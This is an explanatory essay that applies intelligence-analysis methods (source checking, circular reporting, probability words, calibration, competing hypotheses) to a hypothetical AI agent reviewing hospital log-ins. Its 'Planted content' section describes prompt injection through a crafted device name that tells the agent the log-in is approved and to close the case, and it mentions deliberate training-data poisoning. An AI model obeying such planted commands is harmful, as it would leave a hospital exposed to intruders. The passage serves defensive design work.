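| WINPAC's analysts | His reports and older intelligence on Iraq | The transcripts, and a way to check his life story |
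| Drumheller and Henoch | The BND's doubts | Proof that he was lying, and authority over the speech |
| McLaughlin and Tenet | Authority to remove the claim | A clear warning, by their own accounts |
| Powell | The final choice of what to say | Any word of the doubts |

Prados finds Tenet's and McLaughlin's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. But the case does not depend on whose memory is right, because CIA officers had put doubts in writing before the speech and nobody passed them on with the claim. Powell had several days to review the speech, a capable staff and the authority to cut whatever he liked. His reviewers could question CIA specialists, but they never learned of the dispute elsewhere in the agency. A duty officer who reviews an AI agent's work through the agent's own summary could be in the same position.

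If ICD 206 had existed, it might have helped Powell's team, because a frank source summary would have shown how much depended on one man. It would have done less about the missing investigation. Analysts writing an honest source descriptor could have said only that nobody had checked him, and the directive doesn't prohibit issuing an assessment with such a descriptor.

### One origin, several reports

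Powell told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated the defector's account. There were three such sources, and each had provided one report. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought one of them to the DIA. The DIA branch declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another source took back his story after the war.

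These were weak sources, but they were at least different people. In circular reporting, one source looks like several because others repeat its claim without making clear where they got it. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a newspaper might quote an official, a second agency might summarise the newspaper, and the official's own agency might then take the summary as confirmation.

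Something similar happened after the invasion, when troops found two trailers. In May 2003 the CIA assessed that they were probably biological weapons plants. Looking at photographs, Janabi picked out parts that he said resembled those he had described, so the trailers and his account seemed to confirm each other. Investigators later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. Janabi's false claim also strengthened a separate judgment about chemical weapons. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological weapons.

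Treating linked evidence as independent inflates the odds, as with the three hospital log-ins. Suppose an analyst first gives a claim a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Each honest report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, raising them to 27 to 4, or about 87 per cent. If two of the reports copy the other one, the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent.

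The analyst therefore needs to count original sources rather than documents. Shared mistakes and odd phrases can reveal copying, as can dates that show every version appeared within hours of the first. A stronger test is to ask who saw the evidence first-hand. Ten websites might carry the warning about the suspicious address, for example, when only one firm had examined the gang's computers.

Commercial data is harder to trace because vendors buy, combine and resell one another's information. An American standard from December 2024, ICS 206-01, addresses this problem. According to Pangea Research, when a provider did not originate the data, the citation should include who did, where the data is held and any changes made to it. This helps only if the vendor knows these details and is willing to share them.

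### Citations in AI research tools

AI research tools search for material, read it and write an answer with links. A link may lead nowhere. If it opens, the page may not support the sentence beside it. And a page that does support the sentence may repeat another page on the list. Each fault needs its own check:

| Property of the citation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It exists | Software opens the link and compares the title and date |
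| It supports the claim | A reader compares the sentence with the passage |
| It is independent of the others | Someone traces each page back to whoever first observed the fact |

Software can do the first check on every link with little effort. The second check requires reading. A model can help, but it may miss the same qualification that the first model dropped. Checking whether the sources are independent takes the most work, because the evidence is often outside the cited pages.

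Any single figure for "citation accuracy" can leave out these differences. Suppose the hospital agent writes a report with 40 links, of which 38 open and 30 support their sentences. Its accuracy is 95 per cent if we count the links that open and 75 per cent if we count the links that support their sentences. Both figures would be the same even if 24 of the 30 supporting pages repeated one security firm's blog post.

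*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested related skills on work much like the hospital agent's. The test was based on the daily workflow of threat analysts at a large technology company. Models had to sort 488 articles by relevance and urgency, search the web for more about the incidents in 55 of them, and pick out 1,310 technical traces of attacks. They also used 412 articles to write accounts of who was behind an attack and how it happened. Human experts graded these accounts on several qualities, including whether they attributed their sources properly.

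The four models found most of the articles worth pursuing but also accepted many that analysts would have rejected. They struggled to tell correct information from incorrect information. Two had extra training on threat reports. The other two were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were well behind the leading models by late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. The team's remedy was to check outputs against outside databases and have experts correct the system over time, which may well remain useful longer than the scores.

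In the search test, a second model compared each page the first had found with the starting article, and counted the page as useful if it added facts, technical detail or a different perspective. This is a sensible way to measure whether a search finds anything new, but it does not measure whether a page is independent of the article. A page could pass by copying the article and adding an invented detail, while independent confirmation of the same facts could fail because it added nothing new.

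Intelligence agencies now have rules for citing AI tools. Federal News Network reported that the standard, ICS 206-01, covers both classification models and generative AI. Pangea Research reads the standard as treating an AI tool as a source. It explains that analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what a tool contributed, because the model version, settings and wording of the request can all change the result.

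That is right when a model answers from its training alone, since there is no other document to check. When the model has summarised a web page, the page is the source and the model is an intermediary. The hospital centre should record both, so that people can check the page and can tell that a model summarised it before the decision was made.

### Planted content

A citation can pass all three checks and still mislead if an opponent wrote the cited page. ICD 206 lists possible deception among the factors for a source descriptor. The simplest deception is a false report intended for any reader. For example, a ransomware gang could publish a convincing security notice that blames a rival's address, or one that a hospital uses.

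Other planted text is written for the model. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it may follow a command in that material. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An intruder can do this without a website, because log-in records often include a device name that the user can choose. The intruder could choose a name that tells the agent that the hospital has approved the log-in and that the agent should close the case. A person would find such a device name highly suspicious.

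Someone could also plant material long before the agent starts work. In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, former national security officers O'Neil, Lawler and Mears call training data a "contamination channel", because a model takes on the biases and omissions of the material it was trained on, and its users may not know where they are. They are writing mainly about accidental bias, but a deliberate campaign to place false claims across the web could use the same channel. Those claims might then appear in the agent's answers with no link to inspect.

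The centre can limit the damage by separating reading from acting. One model could read outside material but have no power to lock accounts or disconnect networks. Ordinary software would pass on only a few fields from its findings, such as an address and a date, which would keep out hidden commands. A false address would still get through, so the centre would also need evidence that the gang cannot easily forge. A call to the hospital's help desk, using a number already on file, would be harder to fake than five more websites.

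### Running a model like a human source

O'Neil, Lawler and Mears propose that organisations treat generative AI as an intelligence officer treats a human source. Two of the three once ran sources whose detailed, confident reports checked out for months. The sources had learned what their handlers wanted and were filling gaps with plausible guesses, though they were not exactly lying. The three think AI models can fail in much the same way.

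Their first rule is to judge a model by its record on the specific task. The hospital agent's good summaries of threat reports would not qualify it to decide whether a log-in is innocent. They also want a written debrief after each use, modelled on the notes an officer makes after meeting a source. It records the question, the exact prompt, the answer, which parts hold up, what the people involved themselves believe, what they will do and, later, how it turned out. When a provider updates or retrains a model, the organisation should treat it as a new source and test it again. If the model fails on something important and nobody can explain why, the organisation should trust it less.

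The advice comes from experience and reasoning, and none of the three reports a trial in which teams that followed it made fewer errors. The rule on updates still has a firm basis, because a new version can behave differently on the same case. Replaying old log-ins would give the centre a task record within an afternoon, whereas a handler has to wait to see whether a spy's reports prove true. But a record on stolen passwords would not show how the agent handles a gang that plants false evidence.

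The debrief works less well for an agent. In the proposed order, a person forms a judgment after the source check and before anyone acts. The hospital agent may complete all of these steps in seconds, in which case the debrief would only record what had already been done. The order could still work if the software held a request to disconnect the network until the person had reached a judgment, but the delay would be a drawback.

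The advice fits worst where O'Neil and colleagues separate collection from analysis. They would automate collection aggressively and keep interpretation for people, but they count summarising, organising and comparing as collection. All three involve judgment, as when the agent left out the help-desk note about the pharmacist's trip. In a single run, the same model may recall a fact from training, choose which records to read, decide which to believe and draw the conclusion, making it source, collector and analyst at once. A handler can question a spy and an analyst can challenge the handler, but no one independent of the model can question it within that run.

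Asking the model what it is assuming, as the three suggest, can bring out useful objections, but the answers still come from the same source. A second model would be somewhat more independent, although O'Neil and colleagues cite research showing that different models' outputs tend to converge. The centre would do better to give each role a check that does not depend on the model's own account. A claim recalled from training would need a supporting document before it could count as evidence. The centre would check the model's searches against software logs and test how well it draws conclusions on old cases with known answers.

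O'Neil and colleagues also borrow the idea of "burning" a source, which means ending the relationship once its reliability has fallen too far. They apply it to future use of a model. But past use matters too, as when analysts reused the report from the exile group's source after the fabrication notice. If the hospital centre withdraws a model version, or learns that the threat report was false, it needs to find every assessment that relied on that model or report, every label those assessments left in its databases and every account still locked because of them.

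## Stating how sure an assessment is

An assessment can rest on well-checked sources and still be wrong, so analysts have to tell readers how sure they are. The duty officer will treat the pharmacist's log-in differently if an intruder almost certainly has the account than if one might have it. Everyday words for likelihood are unreliable, even among people who have agreed to use them.

### Putting numbers to words

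In March 1951 an American national estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the questioner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

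Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes trying to fix this with a chart. The first version gave separate odds to eleven phrases, which was finer than the evidence could support. The second had five bands, from "almost certain" (about 93 per cent, give or take 6) through "probable" (about 75, give or take 12) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7). Kent kept the word "possible", on its own, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the chart gave language a bogus precision and said many readers would miss the distinctions. Kent deplored this inattention but admitted it was real, and gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

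American analysts have one now. For likelihood, ODNI's ICD 203 requires them to use one of two sets of terms:

| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
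| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The scale has no band for complete certainty. Its bands are also wide, so two analysts who put an event at 56 and 79 per cent would both write "likely". Other organisations define the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives the range for "likely" as 60 to 90 per cent at NATO, 66 to 90 at the European Food Safety Authority and 66 to 100 at the UN's climate panel. A NATO officer could correctly call an event with an 85 per cent chance "likely", while an American analyst would have to call it "very likely".

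Readers don't learn the official meanings just because a table exists. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They then measured how much each answer overlapped with the ICD 203 range.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
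|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% |
| Words with the range in a pop-up | 40% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half the people who had the link clicked on it. The participants were mostly Australian and had no special training, so ministers and commanders might do better. But *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a similar result from another 1,202 online participants, who read a made-up assessment using NATO's scale. They understood it better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words.

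This remedy is easy to apply to an AI agent. The hospital centre's software can require a probability with every judgment and print it beside the word, so that the officer reads "likely (70%)". It can also store the probability, which makes it harder to repeat the judgment as plain fact in a later report. Neither step establishes whether the probability is reliable.

### Likelihood and confidence

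Likelihood is how probable it is that something is true or will happen, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are. The chance of drawing an ace from a shuffled pack is only 1 in 13, but anyone who knows what is in the pack can state that chance with high confidence.

The opposite combination came up in 2007, when American intelligence found that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, retell CIA director Michael Hayden's account of briefing President Bush. Hayden had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But analysts could not find the programme's other parts, such as a plant to extract the plutonium, so Hayden offered the judgment with low confidence. Bush replied that the policy of striking first required an imminent threat, which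 a low-confidence judgment could hardly establish, and he decided against an attack.

ICD 203 prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Readers who see "high confidence" and "unlikely" together can easily blend them into one vague impression. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows that even "high confidence" alone can mislead. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that readers could have taken it to mean that the weapons programmes were 90 per cent likely to exist, or that most analysts agreed they were perhaps 60 per cent likely.

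Under the rule, the agent's report on the pharmacist might read: "An intruder probably has this account (70%). Confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on one threat report from three days ago." The percentage alone would not show the officer that the threat report is the weak point to check.

A confidence rating of "low", "moderate" or "high" still combines several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much the judgment might change with more information. They tested whether these distinctions mattered to 223 officials at the US National War College, most of them military officers. The officials read scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel, in which the likelihood and each kind of confidence varied.

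Each kind affected the answers. When further investigation might change the judgment, officials favoured delay whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it probably wouldn't, disagreement raised support for delay from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. The cases were short and invented, with nothing at stake, but the results suggest that officials can use the finer distinctions if somebody supplies them. The third kind might be the most useful for the hospital, since one call to the help desk could settle the matter.

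### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If the agent puts the chance of an intruder at 70 per cent and the log-in turns out to be innocent, the estimate may have been poor, or this may have been one of the three in ten such log-ins expected to be innocent. Over many judgments, though, overseers can check the agent's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often its judgments turn out to be true. If the agent is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the log-ins it rates at 70 per cent will involve an intruder.

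The Brier score measures accuracy over a set of judgments. For each one, take the stated probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Suppose three versions of the agent judge the same ten log-ins, seven of which involve an intruder:

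| Version | Stated chance of an intruder | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for all ten | 0.21 |
| B | 95% for all ten | 0.27 |
| C | 90% for the seven intruders, 20% for the three innocent users | 0.02 |

Version A scores 0.09 for each intruder and 0.49 for each innocent user, for an average of 0.21. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one log-in from another. Version B is so overconfident that it would have scored better by giving 50 per cent every time. Version C is by far the most useful because it has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Its calibration is imperfect because it is underconfident. Everything it rated at 90 per cent was true, and nothing it rated at 20 per cent was.

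### How accurate analysts are

Intelligence agencies rarely keep such scores. The best-known exception is a Canadian government unit whose analysts put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened.

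The analysts resembled version C. They were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave the overall frequency of the forecast events as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts were underconfident, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that this reflects a professional habit of caution, since analysts must defend their work to sceptical managers and readers.

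The study left out forecasts that were too vague to score, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome. Other forecasts used words such as "could" and had no number. When Mandel and Barnes counted the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent, the score worsened only to 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extended the research to 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

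*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a much larger study, found the opposite bias, overconfidence. It analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Things they called 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so, like version B, they would have done better by always answering 50 per cent. Officials who saw a warning about this bias that took two minutes to read did better, averaging 0.274 against 0.291 for those who didn't.

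The officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions on subjects they hadn't chosen, working quickly and alone. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had a manager review each forecast. The analysts' care and expertise may explain their better results, but their questions may also have been easier, and neither study can separate these causes. Still, it would be risky to trust an agent's unreviewed first estimate as much as the Canadian forecasts.

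The survey also suggests an easy test. Some officials estimated the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement is true than why it is false. The hospital centre could ask one run of its model for the chance that the log-in is hostile and another for the chance that it is innocent. If the two regularly add up to much more than 100 per cent, the model's estimates are biased towards whichever possibility the question mentions.

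Once an agency knows its bias, it can correct for it. Mandel and Barnes found that pushing the Canadian forecasts towards the extremes cut their average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version that kept to the unit's own scale turned 75 per cent into 90, and 90 per cent into 100. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they used to choose it, and they warn other agencies against copying it. The hospital centre should be especially wary of changing 90 per cent to 100, because that removes the officer's warning that the agent might be wrong.

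### The odds at Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates reported from a meeting that March. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95 per cent. Most people put it at about 80 per cent, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60, and some put it as low as 40 or even 30. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Osama bin Laden's Death One Month Later* reports that the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, said 60 to 80 per cent.

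They had all seen the same intelligence. Morell told Obama that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods because of recent successes, whereas his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama complained that the figures "disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser say that he settled on about 50/50. Kay disputes this in *The Point Of Probabilities*, citing Obama's further comments. The Washington Times reported that after the raid Obama called it "a 55/45 situation".

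Friedman and Zeckhauser think the spread of figures needn't have been confusing. If you draw a marble from one of two urns, one with 40 per cent red marbles and the other with 80 per cent, and can't tell which urn it is, your chance of drawing red is the average, 60 per cent. If you think it is twice as likely to be the 80 per cent urn, the chance is 67 per cent. By the same logic, four equally credible estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent average about 69 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest estimate, because it came from a team told to be sceptical.

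Averaging estimates works only when everyone has the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start by giving a war a 5 per cent chance. One learns that a country is secretly importing arms and goes up to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40 per cent. Someone who knew both facts would probably go higher than either, so an average of 35 per cent would be too low. Averaging ten runs of the hospital agent on the same records is reasonable because it would smooth out chance variation, but it would not correct a mistake that all ten share.

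Friedman and Zeckhauser also object to adjusting a probability to be cautious. An adviser doing this might understate the odds that bin Laden is in the compound but overstate the odds of a terrorist attack. In their view, the decision-maker should account for the danger of being wrong when weighing the consequences. If advisers have already allowed for it in the probability, the decision-maker may count it twice.

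This is sound but incomplete, because a single average would have hidden the reason for Morell's doubts, which Obama could reasonably want to hear. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose giving one probability and explaining separately how much it could change. At Abbottabad, how much the probability could change may have mattered more than the probability itself. Obama had asked for more intelligence in autumn 2010. By spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week of waiting gave the people in the compound more time to notice the surveillance.

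Bin Laden was there, which favours the officer who said 95 per cent over Morell, but one outcome can't show which of them was better calibrated.

### AI forecasts and AI guesses

By 2026, AI systems were competing with the best human forecasters. The news agency AFP reported that in September they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

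This is strong evidence that AI can give good probabilities for clear questions about the future. But the hospital agent is a single agent, not a selected team of ten, its evidence may include a false trail laid by a gang, and nobody may ever find out whether some log-ins were innocent. A forecasting contest also gives forecasters little reason to say that a question can't be answered on the available evidence.

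Knowing when not to answer is a separate skill, and the leading models differ widely in it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and allows them to decline. It then takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the percentage that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In November 2026 the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent. In October it was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The settings differed, with Astra and Opus running at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

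Suppose two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first answers 59 per cent wrongly, which is 236 wrong answers, and declines 164. The second answers 4 per cent wrongly, which is 16 wrong answers, and declines 384. A duty officer would have far more false statements to catch from the first. The rate alone is not enough to choose a model, because one that declined every question would score zero, the best possible result. It also measures only facts recalled from training, and a model that guesses about those may guess less often when it is given the log-in records.

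Scoring rules can encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. Analysts have long faced similar pressure from their customers. Kent complained that officials would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" and would ask what the analysts were paid for.

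The centre therefore needs to let its agent report "cannot judge" instead of fifty per cent. Fifty per cent could mean that the agent has weighed good evidence on both sides or that it has found nothing, and the officer would respond to these differently. The centre also has to test the option on old cases in which the records were insufficient. Otherwise it won't know whether the agent uses "cannot judge" when it should or only to avoid tedious cases.

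### When acting costs less than waiting

The right action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the probability. Let *p* be the chance that an intruder has the account, *F* the loss from a false alarm (acting when there is no intruder) and *M* the loss from a miss (failing to act when there is one). Assume for now that correct choices cause no loss.

If the centre acts, it pays *F* only when there is no intruder, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it waits, it pays *M* only when there is one, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

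(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), so the threshold is

*p\** = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Above the threshold *p\**, acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The worse a false alarm is compared with a miss, the closer the threshold gets to 100 per cent.

The hospital has two actions to consider, and each needs its own threshold. The figures below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. Locking the account removes most of the danger from an intruder, so a miss in the second row counts only the harm that could still follow if the centre locks the account but leaves the network connected.

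| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the account | 10 | 90 | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Disconnect the hospital as well | 190 | 10 | 190 / 200 = 95% |

At 70 per cent, an intruder is "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. Locking the account has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 0.7 × 90 = 63 for leaving it open, so the centre should lock it. Disconnecting the hospital has an expected loss of 0.3 × 190 = 57, against 0.7 × 10 = 7 for leaving it connected, so the same judgment does not justify disconnecting it. On these figures, even "unlikely", which starts at 20 per cent, would be enough to lock the account. But a centre that locked every account at just above 10 per cent would shut out an innocent person about nine times in ten, and someone would have to handle the resulting calls.

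The assumption that correct choices do no harm is reasonable for the lock but false for the network, because disconnecting cuts the wards off from their records whether or not there is an intruder. If that harm is 190 either way, disconnecting can't be worth doing to prevent a harm of 10, even when the intruder is certain. Higher stakes could justify it. If the agent finds the intruder already moving between the hospital's machines, locking one account will no longer help, and leaving the network connected might cause a harm of 1,900. Disconnecting then makes sense at any likelihood above 190 / 1,900, or 10 per cent. The agent should therefore look for signs of spread before refining its estimate of who logged in.

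Confidence does not appear in the formula, so a well-founded 70 per cent and a shaky 70 per cent lead to the same decision when the only choice is to act now or do nothing. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this, but point out that decision-makers can usually wait for more information, and a little more information would often change a shaky estimate. In the hospital case, the centre can lock the account at once and then ring the help desk. Friedman and Zeckhauser also give an ethical reason to care about confidence: many people think it wrong for a government to harm someone without solid evidence, whatever the odds. That reason would matter more for disconnecting a hospital than for locking an account.

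The formula also assumes that *p* is accurate. If the agent gives a probability of 97 per cent in cases where it is right only 90 per cent of the time, it will cross the 95 per cent threshold when it shouldn't. Detecting this overconfidence takes many cases. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time will still get ten in a row right about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so a clean record on ten old cases is weak evidence that its 97 per cent is accurate. The centre will have plenty of ordinary log-ins on which to test a 10 per cent threshold, but it may have very few past cases that came close to justifying a disconnection. It may therefore know little about how well calibrated its agent is on disconnections, where a mistake would do the most harm.

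## Testing assumptions and alternatives

The hospital centre has too few past disconnections to know how far it can trust its agent's probabilities, so someone has to examine the reasoning behind each judgment. Two of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203 are meant to make this possible.

The third standard requires analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. In the hospital case, the log-in record and the threat report are information. It is an assumption that the gang still controls the address, and a judgment that an intruder has the pharmacist's account. Analysts must state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain what follows if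 it is wrong. If the gang has given up the address, the centre has little evidence beyond a sign-in from an unfamiliar place.

The fourth standard requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would do great harm. Both standards also call for indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment. For example, an attempt to open the hospital's backup server would make an intruder a more likely explanation.

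Analysts test assumptions and alternatives with methods called structured analytic techniques. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents them as ways to deal with complex events, ambiguous information and the limits of the human mind. In a key-assumptions check, analysts write down everything that must be true for their judgment to hold, then ask why they believe each item and when it might fail. In devil's advocacy, someone builds the best case against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe it. A red team reasons as the opponent would, and might ask how a gang could trick the centre into disconnecting a hospital.

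A devil's advocate has to object even when the judgment is right, so they help most by finding a specific fact or gap that others can check.

### Competing hypotheses at the hospital

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, applied research on human judgment to intelligence work. One chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes the best-known structured technique, which analysts call ACH. It is meant to correct a common habit: analysts pick the answer they suspect, find that the evidence fits it and stop there, without noticing that most of the same evidence fits other answers too. The technique has eight steps:

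1. List the possible explanations, preferably with people who think differently from one another.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything expected but missing.
3. Put both in a table and mark how well each item fits each explanation.
4. Reconsider the explanations, and set aside evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Rank the explanations by trying to disprove them.
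6. Check how much the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, not just the favourite.
8. Say what future events would change the judgment.

The table for the pharmacist's account might look like this. A plus means the evidence fits the explanation, a minus means the evidence counts against it, and a zero means neither.

| Evidence | Intruder preparing a ransomware attack | Pharmacist travelling | Gang staging a false alarm |
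|---|---|---|---|
| The address is unfamiliar | + | + | + |
| Two nurses signed in from the same address | + | + | + |
| A threat report links the address to the gang | + | − | + |
| Nobody has tried to reach other machines | − | + | + |
| The help desk has a note that the pharmacist is flying to a conference | 0 | + | 0 |

The third explanation is that a gang is using stolen passwords to get the hospital disconnected. This is worth separating from an ordinary intrusion because disconnecting the hospital would give the gang what it wants, although locking the account makes sense in both cases.

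The first two rows have a plus in every column, so they give no reason to prefer one explanation to another. Heuer's chapter compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but is little help in identifying the illness. The nurses' log-ins are evidence of this kind, because colleagues sharing a hotel connection would produce the same records.

The method then ranks explanations by how much evidence counts against them. Here the staged false alarm comes first because it has no minuses, although such tricks are presumably rare. Almost any evidence can fit a theory of deception, so such a theory seldom gets a minus. The chapter rightly keeps these theories on the list, since a well-planned deception leaves few traces. It also warns that the count gives only a rough ranking and that the analyst has to make the decision. But the eight steps don't include estimating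 how common each explanation was to begin with, known as its base rate.

Counting minuses also makes no use of the help-desk note, the most useful item in the table. The chapter's optional refinement fixes this by estimating, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Suppose that 2 per cent of staff are away on any weekend, and half of those who travel tell the help desk. If the pharmacist is travelling, the chance of finding a note is 50 per cent. If an intruder has the account, the pharmacist would be away only by coincidence, so the chance is 2 per cent × 50 per cent, or 1 per cent.

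The note is therefore 50 times as likely if the pharmacist is travelling. Leaving the false alarm aside, the agent's original 70 per cent probability of an intruder means odds of 7 to 3. The note changes them to 7 to 150, or about 4 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent threshold for locking the account. The probability would be higher if gangs look for staff who are away.

### What the experiments found

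Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 British analysts, who had just over a year's experience on average. Half, chosen at random, had half a day's training in ACH and then used it. The others used any method they liked. All had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. The researchers calculated that the most likely tribe had a 46 per cent chance and the next most likely 31 per cent.

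Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Fifteen analysts in the ACH group checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one in the other group. But only three in the ACH group took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the other group.

Only five analysts followed the instruction to rank the tribes solely by the evidence against them. Most weighed the evidence for and against each tribe, which was probably wise given the instruction's effect on the help-desk note. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how ACH performs when analysts use it after brief training than of how it performs as Heuer designed it.

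Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave for the four tribes. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. On average they added up to 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. The ACH group was much better at recognising which traits were useful evidence, but its probabilities were no more accurate.

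Simple arithmetic helped more. If an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, and subtracting 5 points from each brings it to 100. Corrections of this kind cut the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, though groups of two or three were enough to get most of the benefit from averaging. Some of that benefit is mechanical, since averaging also reduced the error of random numbers. But averaging improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes too, which it did not do for random numbers. Whenever the agent gives probabilities for competing explanations, the hospital centre's software could easily adjust them to total 100 per cent.

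Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, described evidence in words such as "likely" and in the letters and numbers of the Admiralty code. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The cases had no correct answer, so the study measured whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH did not improve this consistency. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. An analyst could make the same mistake with the hospital log-ins by giving each of the three its own row.

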